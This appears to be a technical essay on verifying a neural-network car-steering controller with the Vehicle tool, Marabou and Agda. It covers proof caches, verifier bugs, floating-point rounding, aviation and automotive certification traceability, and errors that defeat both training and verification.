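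The export turns each logical expression into either a type or a true-or-false value. The property covers every pair of real numbers, which no program can try one by one, so it becomes a type. The condition of an "if" has to remain a true-or-false value because the program must compute it to pick a branch. Daggitt and colleagues use Vehicle's type-checker to work out which form each expression needs.

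### The proof cache

Marabou took about 20 seconds to answer the car's two queries on a mid-range laptop in 2022, and verifying larger networks can take hours. Agda users often recheck a file several times a minute, so running Marabou on every check would make Agda unusable. Vehicle therefore runs the verifier once, as a separate step, and stores the result in a folder called the proof cache.

The cache contains the tree of queries, the answer to each, and the location and hash of every network and dataset file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one weight almost certainly changes the hash. When Agda checks the module, Vehicle recalculates the hashes and compares them with the stored ones, without running Marabou. If the engineer has retrained the network since verification, the hashes differ and the Agda proof fails until the new network passes verification.

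This protection has gaps because, according to Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP*, Agda runs the macro only when it first checks the module or when the module's text changes. If someone replaces the network file during an Agda session, Agda may keep accepting the old result. A final check before release should therefore force Agda to process the module from scratch.

Without a cache, the export command still works, but it writes every property as an assumption. Agda will accept such a module even if nobody has run a verifier. The Rocq export likewise produces an axiom by default, and produces a lemma backed by a hash check only if the engineer supplies the cache. A reviewer has to check which form the module contains.

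In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues pointed out another weakness, which was that Vehicle would still confirm the result if someone edited the exported property, for example by tightening the limit on the controller from 1.25 to 1. Agda would accept a stronger property than Marabou had proved. Vehicle stored a hash of the generated Agda code, but an Agda macro couldn't find the file it was called from, so Vehicle couldn't check that file against the hash.

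### Why the car never leaves the road

With `staysOnRoad` available, the engineer can turn the algebra behind the limits of 3.25 and 1.25 into a proof by induction. The proof needs a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Write p for the car's position, v for its velocity, w for the wind speed and s for the latest sensor reading. Let d = p + v + w, which is where the car will be after the next step if the wind doesn't shift. One condition that works is

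|p| ≤ 3, |s − p| ≤ 0.25 and |d| ≤ 2

At the start all these quantities are 0, so the condition is true. Suppose it is true at some moment, and follow the car through one step:

1. The new position p′ is d plus the wind shift, so it is at most 2 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre. The car is still on the road.
2. The new reading s′ is within 0.25 metres of p′, so both s′ and s are within 3.25 metres of the centre.
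3. `staysOnRoad` therefore applies, and output + 2s′ − s lies between −1.25 and 1.25.
4. The new value of d is output + 2p′ − p. Replacing the positions with readings changes this by at most 0.75, so the new d is within 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 metres of the centre.

The condition is true again, so it remains true however long the car drives. Only the third step uses the network.

The proof would look the same if Marabou had made a mistake. No contradiction would arise in Agda, because some controllers satisfy `staysOnRoad`, such as the one that cancels the forecast perfectly. The theorem would hold for a controller like that, but the car would be running a different one.

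### The implementation gap

Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "implementation gap" for the differences between the network that a verifier analyses and the program that runs. It is separate from the embedding gap, which for the car concerns how a limit of 3.25 metres becomes a limit of 0.90625 on the network's input. Even if an engineer gets that rescaling exactly right, the car's computer, given 0.90625, may not return the output that the verifier's mathematics predicts.

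The theorem about the car therefore depends on the verifier, the conversion between file formats, the arithmetic, the machine that runs the network and Vehicle's compiler. Researchers have found problems with most of these.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

It is hard to measure how often verifiers are wrong, because for most test problems nobody knows the right answer in advance. If no tool in the annual competition finds a counterexample, the organisers treat the network as robust. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built 225 problems for which they knew the answer. In some of them, the first part of the network computes

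t + max(α − x, 0) + max(x − β, 0)

for each input x. This equals t whenever x lies between α and β. If the permitted inputs all lie in that range, the rest of the network always receives the same values, so the label can't change however many layers follow.

All 225 problems have the answer "robust". The table shows what five verifiers returned.

| Verifier | Correct proofs | False counterexamples | Undecided | Error or unsupported |
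|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false counterexamples to numerical tolerances. Several verifiers failed, for instance, when the permitted change to the input was 99.9 per cent of the smallest change that would alter the label. The "known" answers to 53 of the problems come from numerical computation instead of a proof on paper, so a few of them could in principle be wrong.

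A false counterexample wastes an engineer's time but doesn't endanger anyone, and running the network on the reported input usually exposes it. A false proof is far more serious. This set of problems couldn't reveal false proofs because the right answer was always "robust", but a separate test on networks that were not robust revealed one. With a certain option switched on, a popular verifier, which the paper doesn't name, checked each way a requirement could fail but reported only the last result. It therefore declared a network safe when the last check found no counterexample, even if an earlier check had found one. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

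The car's property can fail in two ways, so a bug like this could matter. If an engineer sent both alternatives to a verifier with this bug in a single VNN-LIB query, a controller that steered too far in one direction could pass. Vehicle avoids this particular error by sending Marabou a separate query for each alternative and combining the answers itself.

### Conversion to ONNX

Engineers usually train a network in PyTorch or TensorFlow and then convert it to an ONNX file for the verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this conversion as largely manual and unverified. If the car runs the same ONNX file, a conversion error can't invalidate the proof, because the verifier analysed the converted network, including any errors. The proof may not apply if the car runs the original model, or if the file is converted again for the car's chip.

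The verifier and the software that runs the network may interpret the same file differently. The ONNX documentation describes the convolution operator, which most image classifiers use, in one sentence, essentially that it takes an input and a filter and computes the output. It refers readers to other libraries for the details of several operators, and anyone who writes a verifier has to fill in whatever is still unspecified.

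### Exact and rounded arithmetic

Many verifiers ignore the rounding that happens when a computer runs a network in floating-point arithmetic.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed that this rounding can invalidate a proof. They trained image classifiers to be robust, then darkened test images until the verifier MIPVerify could only just prove robustness around them. They then searched the proved regions for images that the running network labelled differently. They tested 64 images with five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch and found a violation in 82 of the 320 cases.

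| Images | Violations found | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 160 |
| Small colour photographs | 66 | 160 |

A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82. These rates don't apply to ordinary images, since Jia and Rinard chose cases at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove. CROWN, a less precise verifier, was safer here because its looser bounds left a margin. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones.

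The proof about the car has no such margin. If the output computed on board differs from the exact output by up to 0.001, the car could reach 3.001 metres from the centre and receive a reading of 3.251. Marabou's proof does not cover that reading, so the induction fails. The engineer could instead verify the controller with a limit of 1.24, which would allow differences of up to 0.01.

This works only if someone can show that the difference never exceeds 0.01. Jia and Rinard warn against assuming that a small safety margin is enough, because the rounding error can be much larger in some networks, especially if an attacker designed them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) reports that Zombori and colleagues built such a network in 2021. It exploits numerical errors in the verifier's calculations, and it misled three of the eight verifier set-ups that could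 process it.

### The same file on different machines

Because of rounding, the order of operations can also change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. An ONNX file doesn't fix the order of every addition. Graphics processors split sums across many parallel units, and the software may choose a different convolution method or merge layers to save time. The same file can therefore give slightly different outputs on different machines, or on different runs on the same machine.

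These differences are usually tiny in a normally trained network, but Szász and colleagues produced large ones by modifying a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the numerical precision or the order of additions. One version labelled 0.11 per cent of test images correctly when a graphics processor handled them one at a time, and 98.11 per cent when the same processor handled them in groups of ten.

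They gave four such networks to ten verifier set-ups, none of which used Marabou. Each set-up missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks. Several of these verifiers allow for rounding, but they do so to correctly bound the exact output, which isn't what the machine computes. This attack poses little risk to an engineer who trains the car's network and controls the machine it runs on, but more to a company that buys a network from a supplier and relies on a verifier to vet it.

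### The compiler and the exported text

Vehicle's compiler translates the property into both verifier queries and Agda code, and the two must have the same meaning. Daggitt and colleagues' soundness proofs cover the losses and queries but not the export to theorem provers such as Agda.

A probable misprint in the 2022 paper shows how a translation error could go unnoticed. Where the paper prints the intermediate stages of compilation, it gives the limits on the readings as `3.25 <= p0 <= -3.25`, which no number satisfies. The final queries and the Agda code in the same paper have the limits the right way round. If the compiler had used the reversed limits, neither query could have had a solution, and every controller would have passed. An engineer can test for such errors by checking that a controller known to be bad, such as the one that always returns 0, fails verification.

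### Proof certificates

A verifier can support its answer with a certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the certificate is the input itself. If it proves that no counterexample exists, the certificate can be a list of multipliers.

As a small example, the controller that cancels the forecast satisfies 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y = 4 in terms of the network's inputs. One of the car's queries searches for a solution to 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75. Subtracting the equation from the inequality leaves 0 ≤ −1.25, which is false, so the query has no solution. The certificate needs to record only the multipliers, 1 for the inequality and −1 for the equation, and a checker can redo the sum regardless of how the verifier found them. In a real network, each neuron that may or may not replace its value with zero creates two cases, so a certificate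 contains many lists of multipliers.

Marabou can produce certificates for networks built from piecewise-linear functions, like this one. Its own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers, so it is also exposed to rounding errors. Another checker, written in the language and theorem prover Imandra, uses exact arithmetic, which Cordeiro and colleagues report makes it slower. They don't list α,β-CROWN as producing certificates.

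Daggitt and colleagues hope to replace the hashes in the proof cache with certificates that the theorem prover can check for itself. Vehicle's manual still describes the older method, in which Agda and Rocq accept the stored answer if the hashes match. Certificates would remove the need to trust the verifier, but a certificate based on exact arithmetic would not cover rounding in the car's computer.

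### Matching the arithmetic

Verifiers could instead reason about the floating-point numbers the computer uses. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query can specify these with a type such as `float32`, but Vehicle's language still uses real numbers, so an engineer can't yet state in a Vehicle specification which floating-point type the car uses.

Roy and colleagues define a query's meaning by assuming that a network file computes one mathematical function. A machine that adds numbers in a varying order doesn't compute one function, because the same input can produce several outputs. Szász and colleagues expect verifiers to need strong assumptions about the machine. If the order of operations, the precision and the rounding rules are fixed and known, a verifier that follows them step by step can give a sound answer. Fixing them seems feasible for a small controller like the car's, but it would be much harder for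 a large network on a graphics processor and would make the network run somewhat slower.

Quantised networks avoid much of the problem by using integers, often 8-bit ones, because integer addition gives the same answer in any order as long as the sums don't overflow. But quantising changes the network, so the engineer has to verify the quantised version. This requires different methods from those in Marabou or α,β-CROWN, such as reasoning about individual bits or solving integer optimisation problems. In 2025, Daggitt and colleagues still called the best way to handle quantisation an open problem.

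### More theorem provers

Exports to more theorem provers could let an engineer prove safety for a more realistic model of the car. The Agda model moves the car in discrete steps, so its theorem doesn't cover the car's position between them. Daggitt and colleagues mention KeYmaera X, a prover for systems that change continuously, as a possible future target, and Rocq has extensive libraries for probability-related mathematics. The proof would still assume the network's verified property, based on the same verifier's answer.

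## Does a shared source strengthen the trace from requirement to weights?

No identifiable part of the car's network implements the steering limits, so an engineer can't give a certifier the usual links from requirements to code. Certification documents have begun to call for other evidence, and a Vehicle specification can supply some of it.

### What certification documents ask for

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, assumes that people turn requirements into code in stages. Romanski describes two of them in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. High-level requirements state how the software should behave at its boundaries with the rest of the system. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write the code directly from them. According to Parasoft, which sells testing tools, engineers record links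 from system requirements through both levels to the source code, and from requirements to test cases.

A hand-written controller for the car would fit this scheme. Its high-level requirement is the condition on the readings and the output. A low-level requirement could be "return the previous reading minus twice the current one", which takes one line of code. The network has the same high-level requirement but no low-level one. If the readings are 1 and then 2 metres, any output between −4.25 and −1.75 is acceptable, and nobody specifies which one the network should return.

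*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* attributes this gap to non-determinism, because DO-178C's links assume that the same input always gives the same output. It quotes an aviation report that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". But a frozen network gives the same output for the same input, apart from rounding differences. The more basic problem is the missing stage between the requirement and the weights. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, describes this stage as a low-level design that the machine develops and that nobody can trace directly to functional needs.

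For road vehicles, ISO 26262 requires comparable links from each safety requirement to its source, the design that implements it and its verification. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI components.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked out a substitute for the link to code in some detail. Its concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024) lists numbered objectives for applicants seeking approval. The table pairs five of them with what a project using Vehicle could offer.

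| Objective | What the applicant should do | What a Vehicle project could offer |
|---|---|---|
| LM-07 | Give evidence that the training process is reproducible | A training log, which the engineer has to keep |
| LM-10 | Verify the trained model's behaviour against its requirements | The verifier's verdict on each property |
| LM-16 | Confirm that this verification is complete and covers every requirement | A list of properties to compare with the list of requirements |
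| IMP-06 | Verify that conversion and optimisation have not harmed the model's defined properties | The same properties, checked again on the converted file |
| CM-01 | Keep data sets, tools and other records under version control | Hashes of the network and dataset files |

The second objective, LM-10, comes closest to replacing the link to code, as it connects a requirement to the behaviour of the whole model. EASA recommends tests based on the requirements, with an analysis showing that the tests cover all of them. It considers formal methods promising for showing robustness, but currently limited to local evaluations.

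None of the aviation documents on machine learning is a binding standard yet. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish their draft ARP6983/ED-324 in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, due on 31 December. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on EASA's first proposed AI rules closed in March and that the agency had still not published its responses in September. A third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026), adds reinforcement learning.

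The draft standard is also narrow in scope. It covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety, and the draft goes no higher than level C, so it would not apply to a network whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

European and American regulators also give different weight to how a network was developed. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA wants the whole process documented, from the raw data to the deployed model. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft standard emphasises development processes over evaluation of the deployed model. Even so, when Collins Aerospace sought FAA approval for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes, its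 submission described the training data, tools and parameter choices as well as the test results.

### Two chains

Two separate chains can connect a requirement to a network:

```
training trace:      requirement → property → loss → training run → weights
verification trace:  requirement → property → query → verdict → hash of the weights
```

In Vehicle, the training trace and the verification trace both pass through the same property in the specification file. The training trace records how the weights were produced, while the verification trace records whether they satisfy the property, regardless of how they were trained. Anyone with the network, the specification and enough computing time can repeat the verification. The network alone is not enough to confirm the training trace, because training with or without the logical loss can produce the same weights.

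Vehicle's proof cache stores the queries, the verdicts and the hashes, but nothing about training. The engineer has to record separately which versions of the specification and compiler produced the loss, which logic and sampler the training script used, the value of λ, the data, the random seed and a hash of the resulting weights. Without these details, a second engineer can't repeat the training run or tell which requirement it was meant to satisfy.

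The two chains also end at different files. Training produces a PyTorch or TensorFlow model, but Marabou reads an ONNX file, so the files' hashes differ even if the weights are equal. The engineer has to record the conversion or compare the weights in the two files to show that both chains lead to the same network.

### The argument for shared provenance

Shared provenance means that one specification produced both the loss and the query. The argument that it strengthens the trace has four premises:

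1. One text states the requirement.
2. Both translations preserve its meaning.
3. The loss influenced these weights.
4. The verifier's verdict concerns these weights.

If all four are true, a reviewer can trace one sentence in the specification to the same network through both its training and its verification.

With a shared source, the requirement that the car stay on the road has to be connected to the condition in the Vehicle file only once, in the theorem prover, rather than separately for training and verification. There is arguably still more than one text, because the Vehicle condition refers to two readings and an output, not to the road. An engineer may also train with a limit of 1.1 and verify with 1.25. Any output that meets the first limit also meets the second, but the record must include both. A mistake in the shared text affects both training and verification.

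The claim that both translations preserve the meaning is easier to challenge. Daggitt and colleagues prove the loss and the queries equivalent only "in some general sense", and the logic, the sampler and λ affect training but don't appear in the property. But an imprecise loss doesn't necessarily ruin the trace, because the verifier determines whether the network passes. The effect depends on which of Capucci and colleagues' two requirements for adequacy the loss breaks. If a bad network can have a low loss, training may produce one, but verification can expose it. Verification won't reveal the opposite problem, where a good network can have a high loss and training therefore penalises acceptable behaviour.

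The car's loss in Quantitative Linear Logic is a mild example. At a hardness of 1, it works like a steering limit of about 1.16 instead of 1.25. In a traceability audit, this stricter limit would be an orphan, because no requirement calls for it. It is safe, but the engineer should record it because it could make the controller less accurate.

The third premise is ambiguous, because a loss can move the weights during training without affecting where they end up. For example, the one-weight controller outputs −w times the forecast. Suppose the data contain the readings 2 and 1 with a recorded output of −3, from a driver who cancels the forecast exactly. The prediction loss is squared error, the logic is DL2, and λ = 1. Training starts at w = 1/3 with a learning rate of 0.01 and, for simplicity, computes both losses at these two readings.

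| Steps | w | Change due to the data | Change due to the logical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| All later steps | 0.61 to 1 | 0.39 | 0 |

With λ = 0, w also approaches 1, but a little more slowly. The log correctly shows that the logical loss moved the weight, but the engineer would have obtained the same controller without it. The engineer can check whether the loss made a difference by training twice from the same seed and data, with and without the loss, and comparing how the two networks behave. In Flinkow and colleagues' dice experiments, such a comparison suggested that the loss had almost no effect under two of the logics.

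The fourth premise can fail if the verifier analysed a different network from the one on board. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a verifier checks the ONNX translation of a network, not the trained network itself. The remedy is to verify the last file in the chain. Under EASA's objective IMP-06, the applicant lists the properties that conversion should preserve and will probably need formal methods to check them. A Vehicle specification already contains such a list, and rerunning the queries on the converted file takes little effort for a small controller, although this does not remove differences in rounding on the car's computer.

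The common source directly supports only the premises about the text and the translations. A correct loss and query written by hand could influence the same weights and lead to the same verdict. Vehicle's advantage is that nobody has to check whether two hand-written versions agree. For the car, this saves perhaps ten minutes of careful reading. It could save far more for a 300-line specification that changes every month, where a reviewer checking by eye would probably miss something.

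### A network that passes without the loss

Suppose an engineer sets λ to 0, trains the car's controller on data alone, and Marabou finds no solution to either query. The verification trace is complete, but there is no training trace because the property had no effect on the weights. The proof that the car stays on the road is just as strong as if the engineer had trained with the property loss, since no step in it depends on how the weights were trained.

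EASA's guidance on ready-made models supports the same conclusion. An applicant who buys a trained model doesn't have to set training requirements and can rely on the supplier's documentation for much of the rest of the training process. The applicant still has to verify the model's behaviour against the requirements of the system it will be part of.

So once the query has passed, the loss adds no evidence that these weights meet the requirement. Training on the loss may also have left a safety margin or made the network behave well in some other way, but if the engineer can state the margin as a property, the verifier can check it directly. Running the car's queries with 1.1 in place of 1.25 is better evidence of a margin than having trained with 1.1.

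The loss still has practical value, because networks trained without one rarely pass verification for harder properties. A reviewer can also use it to understand why the network behaves as it does, such as why it steers more sharply than the drivers in the data. Claiming certification credit for the loss could take a lot of work, though. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, an applicant who wants the training process to count as evidence of safety should qualify the training tools, which means showing that they are reliable enough for that purpose. For Vehicle, this would presumably cover the loss compiler, the sampler and the machine-learning library. EASA prefers applicants to rely on the training environment as little as possible. An engineer whose network passes the verifier query has good reason to describe the loss in the training record and base the safety claim on the verifier's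 result.

### A network that fails despite the loss

If the engineer trains with the generated loss and Marabou then finds a counterexample, the trace from requirement to weights is complete even though the network violates the requirement. A table of trace links could hide this violation. Its row for the steering requirement might correctly list the specification, the generated loss, the training run and the hash of the weights, but these entries would show only that the engineer tried to meet the requirement. The table therefore needs a separate column for Marabou's result.

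The loss can help explain the failure. For example, if Marabou returns a current reading of 3.25 and a previous reading of −3.25 for the one-weight controller at w = 0.85, then s is about 1.46 and the DL2 loss should be about 0.21. The engineer can compare this value with the loss the generated code returns for these readings, and with the highest loss the search found at the end of training.

| Loss at the counterexample | Highest loss found in training | Likely cause |
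|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0 | The search missed this corner of the region |
| 0.21 | About 0.21 | The data outweighed the requirement, or training stopped too early |
| 0 | 0 | The loss and the query express different requirements |

An engineer could run the same check on a hand-written pair. If the first column contained a 0, they would have to compare both versions with the requirement to see which is wrong. With a generated pair, a 0 would point to an error in Vehicle or in a custom logic, and correcting it would benefit every other project that uses the same code.

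### A network retrained after verification

After verification, the engineer might retrain the controller on a week of new data. The hash in the proof cache then no longer matches, and the old verdict doesn't carry over, even if the weights barely changed. For example, the one-weight controller passes at w = 0.88 but fails at w = 0.87. Retraining on the same loss makes the new network more likely to pass, but results varied widely between runs in published experiments.

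The shared source adds very little here. The requirement hasn't changed, so a correct hand-written loss and query would also still be correct.

Hashes alone don't catch every change that matters to a certifier. A table in EASA's concept paper lists which objectives apply again after different kinds of change. If a developer updates the model using a newer version of the training library, the objectives for both training and implementation apply again. If the same model moves to a new on-board computer, the training objectives need no further work, but all the implementation objectives apply again, including the check that the model's properties are intact. After such a move, the network file and its hash could stay the same, so Vehicle would accept the stored result without a warning.

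The hash can also change when the function does not. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, produces a different file that computes the same function. The verifier then has to run again, which takes extra time but does no harm.

### A requirement that changes

A shared source has its clearest advantage when a requirement changes. According to NASA's handbook, trace links should show what a change affects. With Vehicle, the engineer can find this out by editing the specification, recompiling it and comparing the new files with the old ones.

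Suppose a cheaper sensor raises the largest error, e, from 0.25 to 0.3 metres. If the specification writes its limits as 3 + e and 2 − 3e, the engineer only has to change the value of e.

| Item | Error up to 0.25 | Error up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the readings | 3.25 | 3.3 |
| Limit on s | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| DL2 loss | max(−1.25 − s, 0) + max(s − 1.25, 0) | max(−1.1 − s, 0) + max(s − 1.1, 0) |
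| Range of the network's inputs in the queries | 0.09375 to 0.90625 | 0.0875 to 0.9125 |
| Limits on 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y in the queries | 2.75 and 5.25 | 2.9 and 5.1 |

The engineer should run the new queries on the old network first, because it may not need retraining. A controller with w = 0.9 passes both versions, since its largest s rises only from 0.975 to 0.99. A controller with w = 0.88 passed the old version with a largest s of 1.17 but fails the new one with 1.19, so the engineer has to retrain it with the new loss. In either case, the theorem prover has to recheck the argument about the road with the new numbers.

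The controller with w = 0.9 then has a training trace to a superseded requirement and a verification trace to the current one. This is acceptable for the same reason that a network trained without the loss is acceptable. But the record should not be worded as if training took the new sensor into account.

Regeneration is even more useful when a change affects the verifier's query in a less obvious way. Suppose the engineer changes the rescaling of the readings so that the range from −3.5 to 3.5 metres, instead of −4 to 4, maps onto 0 to 1. The steering requirement stays the same, but every number in the queries has to change. If the engineer updates hand-written training code but forgets the query, the query's old input limit of 0.90625 now corresponds to 2.84 metres, so readings between 2.84 and 3.25 metres go unchecked. A controller that cancels the forecast perfectly would still pass the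 outdated query, so the engineer would have no reason to suspect a mistake. With Vehicle, the engineer changes the rescaling function in the specification, and the compiler recalculates the rest.

The specification must still use the same rescaling as the program that feeds the network. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, loads the rescaling statistics from external files so that the specification and the training use the same input distribution. Because Vehicle stores hashes of its datasets, changing one of these files would also invalidate the stored verification result.

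Daggitt and colleagues describe hashes for networks and datasets but not for the specification. An engineer could edit the steering limit, forget to recompile, and still have a valid stored result for the old limit. The verification record therefore needs to include the specification's version and parameter values. EASA's objective on configuration management would cover both.

Properties in a specification often share definitions, and regenerating the queries can reveal dependencies that nobody has documented. If three of ten properties use a helper function that the engineer has edited, comparing the old and new queries shows which three have changed. The verdicts on the other seven remain valid as long as the network stays the same. But if the engineer retrains the network to satisfy a changed property, all ten need new verdicts, because training can alter any part of the network's behaviour.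 In ordinary software, an engineer can often confine a change to one module and show that it does not affect the others.

Deleting a requirement is harder still. A programmer can remove the lines of ordinary code that implement a requirement, but when an engineer stops running a query, the effect of the loss remains in the network's weights. For instance, training for robustness with one fuzzy logic made Flinkow and colleagues' digit classifier much less accurate, and dropping the robustness query later would not restore the lost accuracy. Identifying the networks with this problem is one of the few tasks that require the training trace rather than the verification trace, because a network can pass a query without having trained on the loss.

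### When the verifier runs out of time

If the verifier reaches its time limit without an answer, the verification trace ends in "unknown", and a complete training trace cannot replace the missing proof. In the 2026 experiments, some of the digit classifiers had trained on the right formula and withstood attacks on more than 90% of images, but Marabou did not prove the property for any of the images.

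A partial answer may still be useful. Suppose Marabou proves that s always stays below 1.25 but times out on the query for −1.25. The argument from the last section then proves that the car can't cross one edge of the road unless it has already crossed the other. This doesn't prove the safety requirement, but it shows the engineer which direction of steering needs further work.

Otherwise the engineer has to rely mainly on tests. DL2's loss at a pair of readings is 0 exactly when the output meets the requirement, apart from rounding, so the engineer can use the same generated function to mark tests as passed or failed. This links the tests directly to the specification. A logic whose sign is sometimes wrong, such as Quantitative Linear Logic at low hardness, is unsuitable for this unless the engineer allows for the error.

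Tests of this kind fit EASA's recommendation of requirements-based testing, but they can miss rare failures. If a network breaks its requirement in one millionth of the region, there is about a 37 per cent chance that a million random tests will all miss the failure.

### Why the trace stops at the whole network

In each of these cases, the traces lead at best to a complete set of weights. Neither chain can single out the weights that implement the steering requirement. To see why, suppose the controller has two weights instead of one, a and b, and outputs −a × b times the forecast. It meets the requirement when a × b is between about 0.872 and 1.128.

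The weights a = 0.5 and b = 2 pass, as do a = 2 and b = 0.5, but a = 0.5 and b = 1 fail. So a = 0.5 is neither right nor wrong by itself, because the requirement restricts only the product of a and b. A real network has thousands or millions of weights that interact in more complicated ways, and the verifier checks their combined effect.

An engineer can't reliably recover the missing link by using the training log to add up how far the logical loss moved each weight. For the one-weight controller trained on the careful driver's data, this total is 0.06, about a tenth of the way from 1/3 to 1. The weight would have reached 1 without the logical loss, so the total doesn't measure what the requirement contributed to the finished controller. In larger networks, each step also changes the gradients that all later steps use, so the effects of the data and the requirement don't separate into two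 sums.

Regulators now want requirements traced to a program's behaviour instead of its parts. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of the FAA's principles, applicants will have to show that an AI system's decisions are traceable to requirements. In the car example, `staysOnRoad` explains why the controller must not return −1 when the readings are 1 and then 2 metres. The verifier's verdict shows that the network never returns −1 for those readings, but no record shows which weights prevent it.

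## When one mistake reaches both training and checking

Vehicle generates the car's loss and its queries from the same file, so a mistake in that file goes into both. The network then learns the wrong requirement, and the verifier proves that the network meets it. Safety engineers call this a common-cause error, a single fault that defeats several safeguards. If the loss and the queries had been written separately by hand, a disagreement between them might have exposed the mistake.

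### A rescaling that doesn't match the car

The specification maps readings from −4 to 4 metres onto the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the team that wrote the car's sensor software used −5 to 5 instead:

```
specification:   x = (r + 4) / 8
car:             x = (r + 5) / 10
```

A reading of 3 metres should reach the network as 0.875, but it arrives as 0.8, which stands for 2.4 metres in the specification. Combining the two formulas gives 8(r + 5)/10 − 4 = 0.8r, so every reading r is reduced by a fifth.

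Training and verification both use the first formula, so neither reveals the mistake. A check for out-of-range inputs wouldn't help either, because plausible readings now produce inputs between 0.175 and 0.825, well inside the range that Marabou covered.

A controller that returns 1.2 minus the forecast illustrates the harm. Its output plus the forecast is always 1.2, just inside the limit of 1.25, so the DL2 loss is 0 everywhere and neither query has a solution. In this example, the car starts at rest on the centre line with a perfect sensor, and the wind shifts by 1 in the same direction at each step.

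| Step | Position with matching formulas | Position with the car's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 3.04 |

The Agda proof is complete, but it assumes that the car's software rescales readings the same way the specification does. Here the software does not, and the car leaves the road at the third step.

A controller that cancels the forecast exactly would stay within about 2.2 metres of the centre despite the same mistake, for any wind and sensor behaviour within their limits. The mistake could therefore go unnoticed with one network and cause an accident after retraining.

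Such bugs occur in practice. A mismatched normalisation scale is one of four preprocessing bugs that *ML-EXray* (2021) ranks by effect on accuracy. The others are a different resizing function, wrongly ordered colour channels and rotated images. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Cidon and colleagues in which 14 to 17 per cent of images received different labels on different mobile devices, partly because of image compression and processing on the devices.

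### What two hand-written versions would have shown

Suppose one engineer writes the training code using the range −5 to 5 from the sensor team's documentation, and a colleague writes the query using −4 to 4. Training produces a controller that cancels the forecast exactly on the real car. Marabou rejects it with a counterexample, such as the inputs 0.90625 and 0.09375.

In the query these stand for readings of 3.25 and −3.25 metres, so the output should be near −9.75. The controller returns about −12.19, which is 1.25 times as much. This matches the ratio of the two ranges, 10 to 8, so a careful engineer could work out what went wrong. If both versions came from one Vehicle file, there would be no such counterexample.

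The two engineers disagreed only because they used different documents. If both had copied −4 to 4 from an outdated design, their versions would have matched, but the car would still have been wrong.

Training data can provide a second source even with Vehicle. If the recorded readings passed through the car's own software, they use the other scale. A network that imitates a careful driver would then break the specification whenever the forecast calculated by the specification exceeded 5 metres. The logical loss would stay above 0, and an engineer might investigate why.

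### A wrong limit and a compiler bug

The controller's limit is 2 − 3e, where e is the largest possible sensor error. When e is 0.25, the limit is 1.25, but an engineer who subtracts e once instead of three times gets 1.75. The loss and the queries both use 1.75, so a controller that returns 1.7 minus the forecast passes verification. With the worst wind and sensor errors, that controller lets the car drift 1.7 + 0.75 + 1 = 3.45 metres from the centre.

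The Agda proof would expose this mistake. Its induction requires the car's next position, before any wind shift, to be within 2 metres of the centre, but the new limit only guarantees that it is within 1.75 + 0.75 = 2.5 metres. Agda can't detect a false assumption about the world, though. If the specification and the Agda model both assume a sensor error of at most 0.25, the proof still succeeds even if the real sensor is sometimes off by 0.3.

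Suppose a compiler bug makes Vehicle read `r ! before` as `r ! now`. The condition on the controller becomes "output plus current reading lies between −1.25 and 1.25", and a controller that returns minus the current reading passes. With this controller, if the wind shifts by 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1, the car's positions are 1, 2, 2, −1 and −4.

A bug that affects only the loss is easier to find, because it makes the loss and the query disagree at some counterexamples. The dangerous bugs are in code that both outputs use, such as the parser and the type-checker. This code is part of a large program. Daggitt and colleagues count 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 of Python in Vehicle's support for training and verification.

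The theorem-prover export also depends on the type-checker. In 2026, Daggitt and colleagues proved on paper that one stage of the export preserves meaning, assuming that the type-checker is correct. If the faulty lookup reached the export too, the proof about the road would fail, because it needs the previous reading. If the export were correct, Agda would accept the proof about the road, even though it relies on a property that Marabou had never checked.

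### Independence and tool qualification

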